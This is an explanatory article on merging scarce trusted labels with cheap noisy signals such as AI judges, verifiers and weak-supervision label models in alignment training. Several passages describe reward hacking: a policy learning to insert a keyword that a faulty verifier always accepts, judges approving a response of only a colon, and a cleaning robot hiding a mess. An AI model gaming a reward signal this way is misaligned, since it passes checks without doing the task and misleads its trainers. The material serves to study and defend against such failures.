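# Combining scarce trusted labels with cheap noisy signals in alignment training

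## Trusted labels, noisy signals and the ways to combine them

Alignment training adjusts an AI model, usually a large language model, so that it behaves as its developers intend. Nearly every method needs some signal that separates good answers from bad ones. A specialist's grade, a proof checker's verdict and an exact match with a known answer are all trustworthy, but they are expensive or available for only a few kinds of task. Other signals cost almost nothing but are often wrong, such as grades from a second language model, hand-written rules that check for a telltale phrase, and learned scorers that rate each step of a calculation. Developers rarely have enough trusted labels, so they look for ways to combine them with noisy signals, which they can produce in whatever quantity they need.

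A *trusted label* here is a judgment that developers treat as correct during training. Trusted labels are scarce because they are expensive to obtain. A *noisy signal* is a cheap automated label or score that is often informative but sometimes wrong. A *pseudo-label* is a label that a model produces and developers then use to train a model.

Suppose a physician has time to grade 100 of a model's medical answers as right or wrong, while an AI judge (a language model instructed to do the grading) can grade a million. Most methods in this field try to do better than either discarding the judge's grades or training on them as if the physician had written them.

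Ye and Benton (2026) tested this case in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, to write plans for alignment research experiments. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, stood in for the human expert, and Haiku 4.5 was also the cheap grader. Even when they stopped before the expert's scores began to fall, training on the cheap grader alone closed only 39% of the gap between the starting model and one trained on expert grades throughout. In a second setting, where the small model Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, the cheap grader closed only 8%. When Ye and Benton kept retraining Haiku's grader on new expert feedback, they closed the whole gap with a tenth of the expert grades.

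Trusting a label, in this sense, is a decision about how to use it, and trusted labels also contain mistakes. When Claude Opus 4.1, the expert in the short-story setting, graded the same task repeatedly, its scores had a standard deviation of four to five points out of 100. Gupta and Joshi (2026) report in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies of automated checkers, that about 20% of the labels are wrong in PRM800K, a set of human grades for steps in mathematical solutions.

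### Two shortages under one word

Researchers call trusted feedback "sparse" in two senses, which have different remedies. Feedback is sparse when few examples have labels, as in the physician's case, where only 100 answers have a grade. It can also be sparse when every answer has a grade, if the answers are long and each grade is a single number. For example, if a forty-step solution goes wrong at step 31, an *outcome reward*, which is one score for the whole answer, is zero. That score doesn't distinguish the thirty sound steps from the bad one.

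An AI judge helps when labelled examples are scarce. Developers use a *process reward model* (PRM), a learned model that scores each step of an answer, when the labels lack detail. These step scores are also noisy, so a developer with a perfectly reliable outcome check for every answer may still have to combine trusted and noisy feedback.

### Where the problem comes from

In AI safety, this problem was first called *scalable oversight*. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016) illustrates it with a robot that cleans an office. The true objective is something like how happy the user would be with the result after inspecting it for a few hours. Nobody can spend those hours on every training example, so training relies on questions that are quicker to answer, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. The paper proposes combining a few evaluations of the true objective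 with frequent evaluations of an imperfect proxy.

Amodei and colleagues formalised this as semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which an agent must do well in every episode but sees its reward in only a small fraction of them. The obvious baseline is to learn from the labelled episodes alone, which is very slow. The aim is to learn almost as fast as if every episode had a label, so the agent must find proxies that predict the true reward and learn when they are valid. A robot might learn that asking "is the room clean?" predicts the detailed evaluation quite well, and later that looking for dirt takes even less effort. Amodei and colleagues also hoped that a reliable but rare evaluation would encourage honesty, since a robot that hides a mess ruins its own easy source of information about the real reward. That hope depends on the evaluation finding hidden messes often enough to matter,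 which they did not test. They also listed a looser alternative, distant supervision, in which people supply noisy hints or rules that each generate many weak labels.

Over the following years, many people came to use "scalable oversight" for a more dramatic situation, where a model's actions have properties too subtle for any human to understand. Shlegeris (2024) objected to that emphasis in *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*. He argued that in the more central case, a human could judge any particular action given enough time, but the AI takes far too many actions for anyone to spend that time on each. Developers must therefore set an oversight budget per action, and that budget determines which problems they can catch. He added that if large models turn out to learn efficiently from few examples, the best plan might be to buy many fewer labels than today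 and pay much more for each. He also separated throughput (too few labels for the money) from latency (labels that arrive too late to help an ongoing training run).

Shlegeris concedes that the distinction between actions that are expensive to check and actions humans cannot understand disappears when the actions are subtle enough. If checking one action costs more than the whole project, it doesn't matter whether humans could have understood it in principle. All the methods for combining labels depend on being able to buy trusted labels at some price.

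Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, gave each kind of label a price. In their classification experiments, noisy labels alone worked best on small budgets, trusted labels alone worked best on large ones, and a mixture worked best in between.

### How a score changes a model

In the simplest kind of training, a model sees a question with a label and learns to reproduce the label. The label here is the *target*, the term for whatever training pushes a model to reproduce or maximize. Much of alignment training uses reinforcement learning instead. The model in training, called the *policy*, writes answers, something scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. The score is a *proxy reward* because it stands in for the true objective. *Reward hacking* occurs when the proxy reward rises while the true objective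 stalls or falls.

Scores can come from a *reward model*, a separate network that learns to predict human judgments, typically from comparisons between two answers to the same question. Once trained on a limited set of human labels, it can produce an unlimited number of noisy ones. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) instead uses a *verifier*, a program or model that accepts or rejects an answer, for instance by comparing the final number with an answer key or running code against tests. Exact checks yield trusted labels at almost no cost, which is a large part of RLVR's appeal. Often, though, the check is inexact. For example, a program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the answer key lists "1/2". Gupta and Joshi cite an audit in which four configurations of common mathematics verifiers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical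 to the reference answer.

The algorithm that turns scores into updates is very often GRPO, group relative policy optimization, which Shao and colleagues (2024) introduced in *DeepSeekMath*. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, and each answer gets an *advantage*, a measure of how much better it scored than the group's average:

advantage = (reward of the answer − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

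Training then raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of the others. An older method, proximal policy optimization, trains a second network about as large as the policy to estimate how good an answer to expect. GRPO doesn't need this network because it uses the group average instead. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than other methods because an answer's advantage depends only on how it compares with the others in its group. Shao and colleagues sampled 64 answers to each question.

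Eight are enough to show the arithmetic. Suppose two of eight answers are right and earn 1, and six are wrong and earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each right answer has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 ≈ −0.58. Other groups of eight give other values:

| Answers rewarded, out of eight | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage if rewarded | Advantage if not |
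|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.500 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 2 | 0.250 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An outcome reward gives every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer the same advantage, so the thirty sound steps in the forty-step solution are penalized along with the bad one. With a process reward model (PRM), Shao and colleagues set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalized scores of the steps that follow it.

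In the last row of the table, all eight answers score the same, whether all right or all wrong, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (Nie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found this in 69% of groups during one training run on grade-school mathematics with four answers per group. The figure would have been 12.5% if the model had had a 50% chance of getting each answer right, but most questions are either easy for a model or far too hard. *DAPO* (Yu and colleagues, 2025) draws extra prompts and discards those whose answers are all right or all wrong. Its model's score on a competition mathematics test rose from 42 to 50 with the addition of this filter, the last of the paper's changes. A noisy signal may offer another solution, because a judge or a PRM can still rank eight answers that an exact check has scored alike.

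Suppose the policy cannot solve a prompt, so all eight of its answers are wrong, and an AI judge that accepts 10% of wrong answers scores them. The chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. If it accepts exactly one, that answer's advantage is +2.65, the largest possible in a group of eight. More than half of these groups therefore produce an update, and every such update rewards a mistake. How much harm this does depends on whether the rewarded mistakes have anything in common.

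### Random, systematic and exploitable errors

A verifier or judge can accept a wrong answer (a false positive) or reject a right one (a false negative). The pattern of these errors matters as well as their direction. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes random errors from systematic ones, a distinction Gupta and Joshi later applied to the 58 studies in their synthesis. An error is *random* if its probability depends only on whether the answer is right, and it is usually modeled as a biased coin flip. An error is *systematic* if its probability depends on some other property of the prompt or the answer.

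To study systematic errors, Egashira and colleagues built faults into a perfect checker for arithmetic problems. One version rejected correct answers that contained a particular formatting mark, and another rejected correct answers in English. A third accepted wrong answers that were close to the right number. Others accepted any response that contained a chosen keyword, such as "python".

Some of these faults are worse for training than others. If a checker rejects English, a policy can at most learn to answer in another language, and its answers still have to be right. A keyword that guarantees acceptance is worse, because the policy can use it to earn reward without doing the task. Gupta and Joshi call a systematic false positive *exploitable* when the policy can produce its trigger often enough for training to reinforce it. These triggers can be very simple. For example, researchers have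 got AI judges to approve a response containing only a colon.

Another advantage of random errors is that they let through the same share of wrong answers whatever the policy writes. The rate of systematic errors changes as the policy's answers change. Suppose 1% of a model's wrong answers contain the magic keyword. An audit before training will find a false positive rate of about 1%, and the verifier will look excellent. If the policy then learns to put the keyword in every answer, the false positive rate rises to 100%, even though the verifier hasn't changed. Egashira and colleagues found that the outcome of training depended far more on the pattern of errors than on any rate measured at the start.

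### How much of the signal survives

For random errors there is a neat formula. Let the true reward be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and let FP and FN be the rates of false positives and false negatives. A wrong answer earns a noisy reward of 1 with probability FP, so its expected noisy reward is FP. A right answer earns 1 unless the judge rejects it, so its expected noisy reward is 1 − FN. The step from wrong to right is therefore worth (1 − FN) − FP, and one line covers both cases:

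E[noisy reward | true reward] = FP + (1 − FP − FN) × true reward

Statisticians call the factor in brackets, usually written *J*, Youden's index. With 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, *J* = 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. A wrong answer earns 0.1 on average and a right one 0.8, so the judge preserves 70% of the true difference between them.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, which removes the constant. In the group with two right answers out of eight, the expected mean of the noisy rewards is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.275. A right answer's expected reward is 0.525 above that mean and a wrong one's is 0.175 below it, exactly 0.7 times the 0.75 and 0.25 that a perfect verifier would give. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation, which changes this ratio slightly. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) shows that the expected gap in advantage between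 right and wrong answers is J divided by the standard deviation of the noisy rewards. For a policy that is right a quarter of the time, the gap is about 1.57, compared with 2.31 for a perfect verifier.

A verifier with J = 1 makes no errors. At J = 0 it accepts right and wrong answers equally often, so it provides no information, even if it accepts 90% of both. Below zero, it accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, where a rule-based checker had no false positives and a 10.4% false negative rate (J ≈ 0.90), while a language model used as the verifier had a 33.6% false positive rate and a 16.2% false negative rate (J ≈ 0.50).

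All of this requires that errors depend only on whether the answer is right. A false positive rate of 10% could mean that every wrong answer has a 10% chance of passing, or that a tenth of the wrong answers contain a keyword and always pass, while the others never do. In both cases FP is 0.1 and, with 20% false negatives, J is 0.7. But in the second case, a wrong answer with the keyword always gets a reward of 1, while an ordinary right answer gets 0.8 on average, so a wrong answer gets the highest average reward, and this can't be detected from J.

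A judge's J also varies with the subject and with the model whose answers it judges. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Gemma 4 31B judge answers to exam questions by two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. In mathematics its J was 0.64 for one and 0.67 for the other. In biology it was 0.18 for Gemma 3 and 0.53 for Qwen 2.5. An error rate that depends on which model wrote the answer is by definition a systematic error, so the random-error formula is only an approximation here, and it is a poor one for biology.

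### A million noisy labels against a hundred trusted ones

The simplest quantity to estimate with the physician and the judge is the model's accuracy, the share of its answers that are right. The same formula applies, with accuracy in place of the true reward. A judge with a 10% false positive rate and a 20% false negative rate will approve a share of answers equal to 0.1 + 0.7 × accuracy. If the model is right half the time, the judge approves 45% of its answers, five percentage points below the true accuracy.

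Collecting more grades from the judge does not remove its five-point bias. The standard error of a share *p* estimated from *n* independent labels is √(p(1 − p)/n), which for a million grades is about 0.05 points. The judge's estimate will therefore be within a tenth of a point of 45%, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the true value. The physician's 100 yes/no grades have no such bias, but their standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5/100) = 0.05, or five points, so the typical error is about the same. With 400 grades, the physician's standard error falls to 2.5 points, while the judge's error stays at about five points.

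A judge can sometimes be as useful as an expert. One with a bias of one point would match about 2,500 trusted labels on this question, more than many projects can afford. But nobody can learn the size of the bias from the judge's output alone, and it changes with the model under test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) showed that a judge that makes errors overstates low accuracies and understates high ones. The judge in the example overstates accuracies below one third and understates those above it. A model that is right 20% of the time appears to score 24%, and one that is right 80% of the time appears to score 66%, so a true difference of 60 points shrinks to 42. The paper also showed that a small set of answers with both human and AI grades can correct the estimate, and that once AI-graded answers are plentiful, the remaining uncertainty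 depends only on the number of human grades.

Training a model requires broader coverage than measuring an average, because the model needs examples across all the questions it will meet. The 100 trusted grades cover very few of those questions, while the judge's million labels cover far more. Random errors in the judge's labels largely cancel over so many examples, but a model that learns to reproduce the labels perfectly also reproduces whatever bias they share. How much of that bias ends up in the finished model depends on how developers use the noisy signal.

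A noisy signal can be the *target*, with the model trained directly on the judge's grades, biases included. It can be a *corrected target*, with the physician's grades used to estimate the judge's errors and adjust for them before or during training. As a *prior*, it supplies a starting belief or a starting model that later trusted labels can override. As a *regularizer*, it adds a term to the training objective that pulls the model towards some behaviour, while the main target comes from trusted labels. As a *fallback*, it has influence only where a trusted check cannot decide, as when eight answers to the same prompt all fail the check and only the judge can rank them.

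## Noisy signals as targets: merging many noisy votes into one label

A model trained to match one AI judge's grades also learns that judge's mistakes. A developer with several noisy signals can first merge them into a single label, hoping that where one signal is wrong, the others will outvote it. The study of how to do this is called programmatic weak supervision. Its central technique is to estimate each signal's accuracy from the votes, without any trusted labels. This technique relies on an assumption about errors that is far from true for AI judges.

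### From rules to training labels

*A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) traces the field to a 2016 paper on "data programming" by Alexander Ratner and colleagues, which introduced the method, and to their 2017 system, Snorkel. The procedure has three steps.

The first is to write *labeling functions*, small programs that either vote for a label on an example or abstain. For the physician's medical answers, one function might vote "wrong" when an answer recommends more than the maximum dose in a drug database, and abstain otherwise. Another might vote "right" when the answer cites a current guideline. The AI judge, which never abstains, can also serve as a labeling function, as can an older classifier or a crowd worker. Running *m* functions over *n* unlabeled answers produces a table of votes with *n* rows and *m* columns, usually full of gaps and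 contradictions.

Next, a *label model* merges each row into one label, often a probability such as "72% likely to be wrong". Majority vote is the simplest label model, and it counts every function equally. More elaborate ones estimate how accurate each function is and weight its votes accordingly. Nobody knows the true labels, so these models look for the accuracies that make the observed votes most probable. If L is the table of votes, Y the unknown true labels and θ the accuracies, they maximize

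P(L; θ) = Σ P(L, Y; θ)

where the sum runs over every possible assignment of true labels. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 reaches an answer by alternation. It guesses the labels, measures each voter's error rates against those guesses, uses the error rates to improve the guesses, and repeats.

Finally, the developer trains a model on the merged labels. If a merged label gives an answer a 72% chance of being wrong, training pushes the model to predict 72% rather than certainty. The model reads the whole answer, so it can also grade answers on which every rule abstained. In alignment work, it is usually a reward model or a verifier.

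### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

Suppose three voters label every answer +1 for right or −1 for wrong. We assume that half the answers are right and that each voter is as accurate on right answers as on wrong ones. We also assume *conditional independence*, which means that once the true label is fixed, one voter's mistakes carry no information about another's.

Let Y be the true label, λ₁, λ₂ and λ₃ the votes, and *p* a voter's accuracy. The product λY is +1 when the voter is right and −1 when the voter is wrong, so its average is

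a = p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1

Under these assumptions, *a* equals Youden's index *J*, so it is 0 for a coin flip and 1 for a perfect voter. Nobody can measure *a* directly without knowing Y. But anyone can multiply two votes together, which gives +1 when the voters agree and −1 when they don't. Because Y² = 1, the product λ₁λ₂ equals (λ₁Y)(λ₂Y), and conditional independence allows its average to be split in two:

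E[λ₁λ₂] = E[λ₁Y] × E[λ₂Y] = a₁a₂

With balanced classes, the quantity on the left is simply the correlation between the two voters. Suppose voters 1 and 2 agree on 74% of answers, voters 1 and 3 on 71%, and voters 2 and 3 on 78%. Subtracting disagreements from agreements gives correlations of 0.48, 0.42 and 0.56:

a₁a₂ = 0.48, a₁a₃ = 0.42, a₂a₃ = 0.56

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third gives a₁² = 0.48 × 0.42 / 0.56 = 0.36. So a₁ = 0.6, and the other equations give a₂ = 0.8 and a₃ = 0.7. Since p = (1 + a)/2, the voters are right 80%, 90% and 85% of the time. FlyingSquid, a label model from 2020, recovers accuracies from triplets this way.

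The equations have a second solution, a₁ = −0.6, a₂ = −0.8 and a₃ = −0.7, in which the three voters are wrong 80%, 90% and 85% of the time. They would agree with one another exactly as often as voters who are right at those rates. A developer can't tell the two cases apart from the votes alone, so they have to assume that the voters are mostly better than chance, or check with a few trusted labels.

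Once the accuracies are known, the votes can be merged by multiplying odds. A vote from someone with accuracy *p* shifts the odds by a factor of p/(1 − p), which is 4, 9 and about 5.7 for these three voters. If all three vote "right", the odds are 204 to 1, or 99.5%. If only the second voter does, the odds are 9 / (4 × 5.7), or about 0.4, and the merged label is 28% "right". If the other two voters were only 70% accurate, the same votes would give 62%, so the more accurate voter would overrule the other two, which can't happen under majority vote.

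### Voters with a shared bias

The calculation treats all agreement as a sign of accuracy. Suppose instead that three AI judges are each right 70% of the time. The first two both favour long answers, so they agree with each other 90% of the time, compared with 58% for independent judges of the same accuracy. The third makes its mistakes independently. The correlations are now 0.8 for the biased pair and 0.16 for each of the other pairs, and the same algebra gives a₁² = 0.8 × 0.16 / 0.16 = 0.8. The label model's accuracy estimates are therefore 95% for each biased judge and 59% for the independent one.

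The merged labels are badly overconfident. When the biased pair approves an answer and the third judge rejects it, the label model gives the answer a 99.6% chance of being right, but the true figure is 53%. More votes from the same judges won't expose the problem, because two skilled judges and two judges with the same bias can produce identical tables of votes. Álvarez, Mazuelas and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Programmatic Weak Supervision with Confidence Intervals for Label Probabilities*, warn that a developer could keep only labels with a predicted probability above 0.9 and still have just 60% of them be correct. Their alternative makes no assumption about how the functions depend on one another. They consider every set of label probabilities that fits the functions' observed behaviour and bounds on their errors, then report an interval for each group of labels.

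How much do real AI judges share their mistakes? Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven companies 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The reference answer to each was the majority view of 100 human annotators. Kohli then used a standard formula from survey statistics to convert the judges' average error correlation, 0.391, into an effective number of independent votes:

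effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × average correlation) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.18

With a correlation of 0.391, adding more judges can never raise the effective number of independent votes above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and a predicted 94% for independent judges of the same quality. Even unanimous votes were wrong 9% of the time.

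Choosing judges from different companies didn't help much, and each of the three most correlated pairs combined judges from different companies. Asking the judges to reason step by step made the correlation worse. More sophisticated ways of merging the votes didn't fix the problem either. Dawid and Skene's method scored 70.7%, below plain majority vote, as one would expect from an algorithm that gives more weight to judges who agree with each other.

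The choice of questions may explain some of this. Kohli drew a third of them from those on which the human annotators disagreed most, where a "wrong" answer may just be one that a minority of annotators chose. But on the 179 questions where at least 80% of annotators agreed, the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes.

Newer judges are more accurate than those in that panel, which included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but their errors seem to be more correlated. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one of two answers is known to be better. Each model was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three together were worth only 1.4 independent votes. Ten weaker judges, made from five small open models with two prompts each,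 were worth about 3.5 on a larger set of RewardBench pairs.

Effective votes measure redundancy and are a poor guide to accuracy. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six frontier ones, the number of effective votes doubled from 1.9 to 3.8, but the majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone.

One response is to include the shared bias in the label model. In *CARE*, Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026) assume that judges' scores reflect both true quality and hidden factors, such as verbosity, that sway several judges together. They separate the statistical links among the scores into direct connections between particular judges and a few factors that affect many judges. Across 12 benchmarks, this cut the error of merged scores by up to 26.8% compared with existing methods. Kohli doubts that any such method can help much when the judges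 provide so little independent information, though Kohli's experiments did not include CARE.

CARE also has to identify which hidden factor is quality. By default, it picks the factor that influences the judges most. If length influences all of them more than correctness does, CARE picks length. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated answers when the default may fail. Hossain and colleagues likewise use trusted examples to measure which judges err together and to choose a voting rule. When they applied their selector to eight sets of factuality questions, with 100 human labels for each set, it chose plain majority vote every time.

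### Merging verifiers and preference votes

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2026) describes Weaver, the system with the most impressive results for alignment-style signals. Llama 3.3 70B, which has no special training for reasoning, wrote 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge problems, and Weaver had to pick a correct one. The votes came from 33 open reward models and AI judges, none larger than 72 billion parameters.

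Individual verifiers differed in success rate by as much as 37.5 percentage points, so weighting them well mattered. With trusted labels for all the data, the best weighted combination beat a simple average by up to 11.2 points. With labels for only 1% of the data, accuracy fell by 20.1% on average. Weaver therefore uses its few trusted labels for a much easier job, which is estimating the overall share of right answers. That number replaces the assumption of balanced classes in the three-voter example. For any two verifiers S₁ and S₂, conditional independence gives

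P(S₁, S₂) = P(S₁ | right) P(S₂ | right) P(right) + P(S₁ | wrong) P(S₂ | wrong) P(wrong)

The left side comes from counting votes, and P(right) comes from the trusted labels, so only the verifiers' accuracies are unknown. Weaver converts every score to a yes or a no, discards the worst verifiers, and finds the accuracies that best fit these equations for all pairs at once.

| Method | Average accuracy | GPQA Diamond (hard science questions) |
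|---|---|---|
| First answer | 68.4% | 42.9% |
| Most common answer of 100 | 72.2% | 47.4% |
| Simple average of ten top reward models | 69.1% | 41.3% |
| Weaver | 87.7% | 72.1% |
| Perfect verifier | 91.9% | 81.0% |

This works well even though AI judges are far from independent, probably in part because the verifiers varied so much in quality. A label model can help a lot just by ignoring the bad ones, even if it misjudges the rest. Picking the best of 100 answers also depends only on their ranking, so an overconfident 99.6% does no harm if the answer belongs at the top. The gains did shrink as verifiers were added, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute to correlated biases on hard examples.

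They also trained a 400-million-parameter model on Weaver's merged labels, which is the third step of the weak supervision recipe. On GPQA Diamond, this model kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance with a tiny fraction of the compute. But they did not use the labels to train the model that writes the answers, and mention this only as future work. If trained against the merged score, that model could have learned what the verifiers wrongly accept.

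Hauptvogel, Ostendorff and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Modeling with Weak Supervision for Language Models*, came closer to ordinary alignment training, with weaker voters. They wrote rules for predicting which of two answers people prefer, merged them with Snorkel's label model, and trained reward models on a mixture of original and merged labels. Most of the rules were very crude. This is how often some of them were right, on the pairs where they voted:

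| Rule: prefer the answer that... | Human preferences (HH-RLHF) | GPT-4 preferences (UBP) |
|---|---|---|
| is longer | 52.4% | 67.4% |
| contains more numbers | 53.3% | 71.7% |
| has less varied vocabulary | 53.7% | 63.9% |
| is harder to read | 52.7% | 57.8% |
| *Merged label* | 53.2% | 66.0% |

On the human preferences, merging several rules that were close to chance produced a label that was also close to chance. On the GPT-4 preferences, the merged label did no better than length alone, which voted on 95% of pairs and would have scored 66.6% overall if coin flips had decided the rest. The rules are probably too alike. Longer answers tend to contain more numbers and repeat more words, so the label model receives several versions of the same vote. In one case, a user asked what year Nebraska joined the union, and the merged label ranked the reply "What year?" above the correct answer,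 "1867".

Even so, the merged labels sometimes helped the reward models. With 1,448 human-labelled pairs, adding 1,051 merged labels raised the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 53.1% to 54.1%. With 7,236 pairs or more, merged labels did not improve the score. Adding too many could also lower it. On another set of GPT-4 preferences with 2,419 original labels, adding the 1,890 most confident merged labels raised the score from about 61% to 63.4%, but adding 21,242 merged labels lowered it to 59.3%.

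The largest gain, from 71.2% to 78.2%, came when Hauptvogel and colleagues added 16,522 merged labels to 989 original ones from MT-Bench, a small dataset whose test set had only 386 pairs. All these figures are the best of several attempts, chosen by test score, so they probably overstate how well the method works.

Language models can now write better rules. In *Codifying the Judge*, Huang, Qiu and Sala (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write 80 scoring programs in Python. They then used 500 trusted examples per dataset to set each program's threshold for abstaining and to choose the best programs. On five preference datasets, committees of fewer than 20 programs averaged 78.1% accuracy, compared with 85.7% for GPT-5 with reasoning. On RewardBench, a reward model trained on the programs' labels beat one trained on a proprietary language model's labels, at a fiftieth of the cost in model calls.

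### What the trusted labels could do alone

If a method for learning without trusted labels needs those 500 trusted examples for setup, would it be better to train on them directly?

Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2023) examined that question in *Weaker Than You Think* by testing five weak supervision methods on eight English datasets, for tasks such as sorting news by topic and finding names in text. The labeling functions were mostly simple rules, and the final model was always RoBERTa-base, a small language model from 2019. Earlier studies had reported good results from such methods, but they used trusted validation labels to choose settings and decide when to stop training. When Zhu and colleagues used noisy validation labels instead, or none at all, none of the methods improved meaningfully on the merged labels it had learned from.

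The stopping point mattered. Early in training, a well-pretrained model learns the general pattern behind the noisy labels and outperforms them. With more training, it starts to copy the rules' mistakes, and detecting when this begins requires trusted labels.

Zhu and colleagues then made a more damaging comparison by training directly on the validation labels. With fewer than five trusted examples per class, COSINE, one of the best weak supervision methods, still did better. With ten per class, direct training beat COSINE on three of the four text classification tasks, and 10 to 20 were often enough for identifying relationships between entities. Finding names took more, from 50 labelled sentences on one dataset to 400 on the other, but even 400 was only 0.3% of the number of noisy examples COSINE had used.

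By this standard, a developer with 500 trusted preferences should compare any committee of programs with a reward model trained on the 500.

Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) replied in *Stronger Than You Think* that the eight datasets were too easy. They reproduced the earlier results, then built a benchmark with more classes, less balanced classes and tasks that require expertise, such as spotting unfair clauses in terms of service. For each task they looked for the crossover, the number of trusted labels at which training on those labels alone catches up with the best method that also uses noisy ones. On four of the six older tasks they tested, the crossover came at fewer than 200 labels. The newer or improved tasks needed more:

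| Task | Classes | Trusted labels at crossover | Average per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking77 (bank customers' queries) | 77 | more than 1,000 | more than 13 |
| Amazon31 (product reviews) | 31 | more than 1,000 | more than 32 |
| ChemProt (chemicals and proteins), old rules | 10 | about 800 | about 80 |
| ChemProt, improved rules | 10 | about 1,600 | about 160 |
| Claude9 (unfair contract terms) | 9 | none with 200 | more than 22 |

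Judging by the last column, the two papers seem to disagree less than their titles suggest. For Banking77, a thousand labels is about 13 per class, close to the ten per class in the original criticism. The criticism, however, compared training directly on trusted labels with methods that used them only for validation. Zhang, Cai and colleagues let the weakly supervised model train on the noisy labels and then on the trusted ones, which makes better use of both.

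ChemProt is the strongest evidence for the reply. Better rules, written with advice from a doctoral student in neuroscience, doubled the crossover, while improving the label model achieved much less. Majority vote and Dawid and Skene's method did best overall, ahead of Snorkel and FlyingSquid, so improving the voters seems to help more than improving how their votes are combined. However, the rule writers for Amazon31 studied 250 trusted examples, which could also have been used as training data.

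Neither paper tested preferences between a language model's answers, but Hauptvogel and colleagues' results give a rough crossover for them. For human preferences, merged labels still helped a little with 2,895 trusted pairs but not with 7,236. For GPT-4's preferences, they still helped a little with about 5,000. Both tasks have only two classes, so having few classes does not guarantee an early crossover. The physician's 100 grades would probably be enough to beat merged votes at classifying film reviews as positive or negative. If medical answers are as hard to grade as preferences are to predict, 100 grades would not be enough, and even crude votes could add something.

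## Correcting noisy targets with a model of their errors

The physician's 100 grades may be too few to train a good grader, but a developer can still use them to find out how the AI judge goes wrong. If the judge grades the same 100 answers, the developer can count how often it rejects correct answers and accepts wrong ones, then allow for those errors when training on the judge's other million grades. Correcting for such errors is a standard problem in the study of label noise, where researchers developed most of the methods for image classifiers. Many of these methods assume that the chance of an error depends only on the true label.

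### Two ways to correct a loss

A *transition matrix* lists the probability of each noisy label for each true label. For the judge with 10% false positives and 20% false negatives, it is:

| | Judge approves | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Answer is right | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Answer is wrong | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The determinant of this matrix, 0.8 × 0.9 − 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.7, is Youden's *J*.

Patrini, Rozza and colleagues (2016), in *Making Deep Neural Networks Robust to Label Noise*, described two ways of using the matrix. The *forward correction* adjusts the model's prediction before comparing it with the noisy label. Let *q* be the model's probability that an answer is right. If *q* is accurate, the judge should approve the answer with probability

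0.8q + 0.1(1 − q) = 0.1 + 0.7q

The loss is then −log(0.1 + 0.7q) when the judge approves and −log(0.9 − 0.7q) when it rejects. Suppose the judge approves 66% of answers of a certain kind. An uncorrected model learns to predict 66%. With the correction, the loss is lowest where 0.1 + 0.7q = 0.66, so the model learns q = 0.8, which is the true share of right answers.

The *backward correction* leaves the prediction alone and changes the loss. Let ℓ₁ = −log q be the ordinary loss on a right answer and ℓ₀ = −log(1 − q) the loss on a wrong one. We need a loss A for approvals and a loss B for rejections that average out to the true loss in both cases:

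0.8A + 0.2B = ℓ₁
0.1A + 0.9B = ℓ₀

Solving these equations gives

A = (0.9ℓ₁ − 0.2ℓ₀) / 0.7
B = (0.8ℓ₀ − 0.1ℓ₁) / 0.7

For a prediction of q = 0.8, ℓ₁ is 0.223 and ℓ₀ is 1.609, so A = −0.173 and B = 1.807. Although A is negative, the average loss on a right answer is 0.8 × (−0.173) + 0.2 × 1.807 = 0.223, the same loss a trusted label would give.

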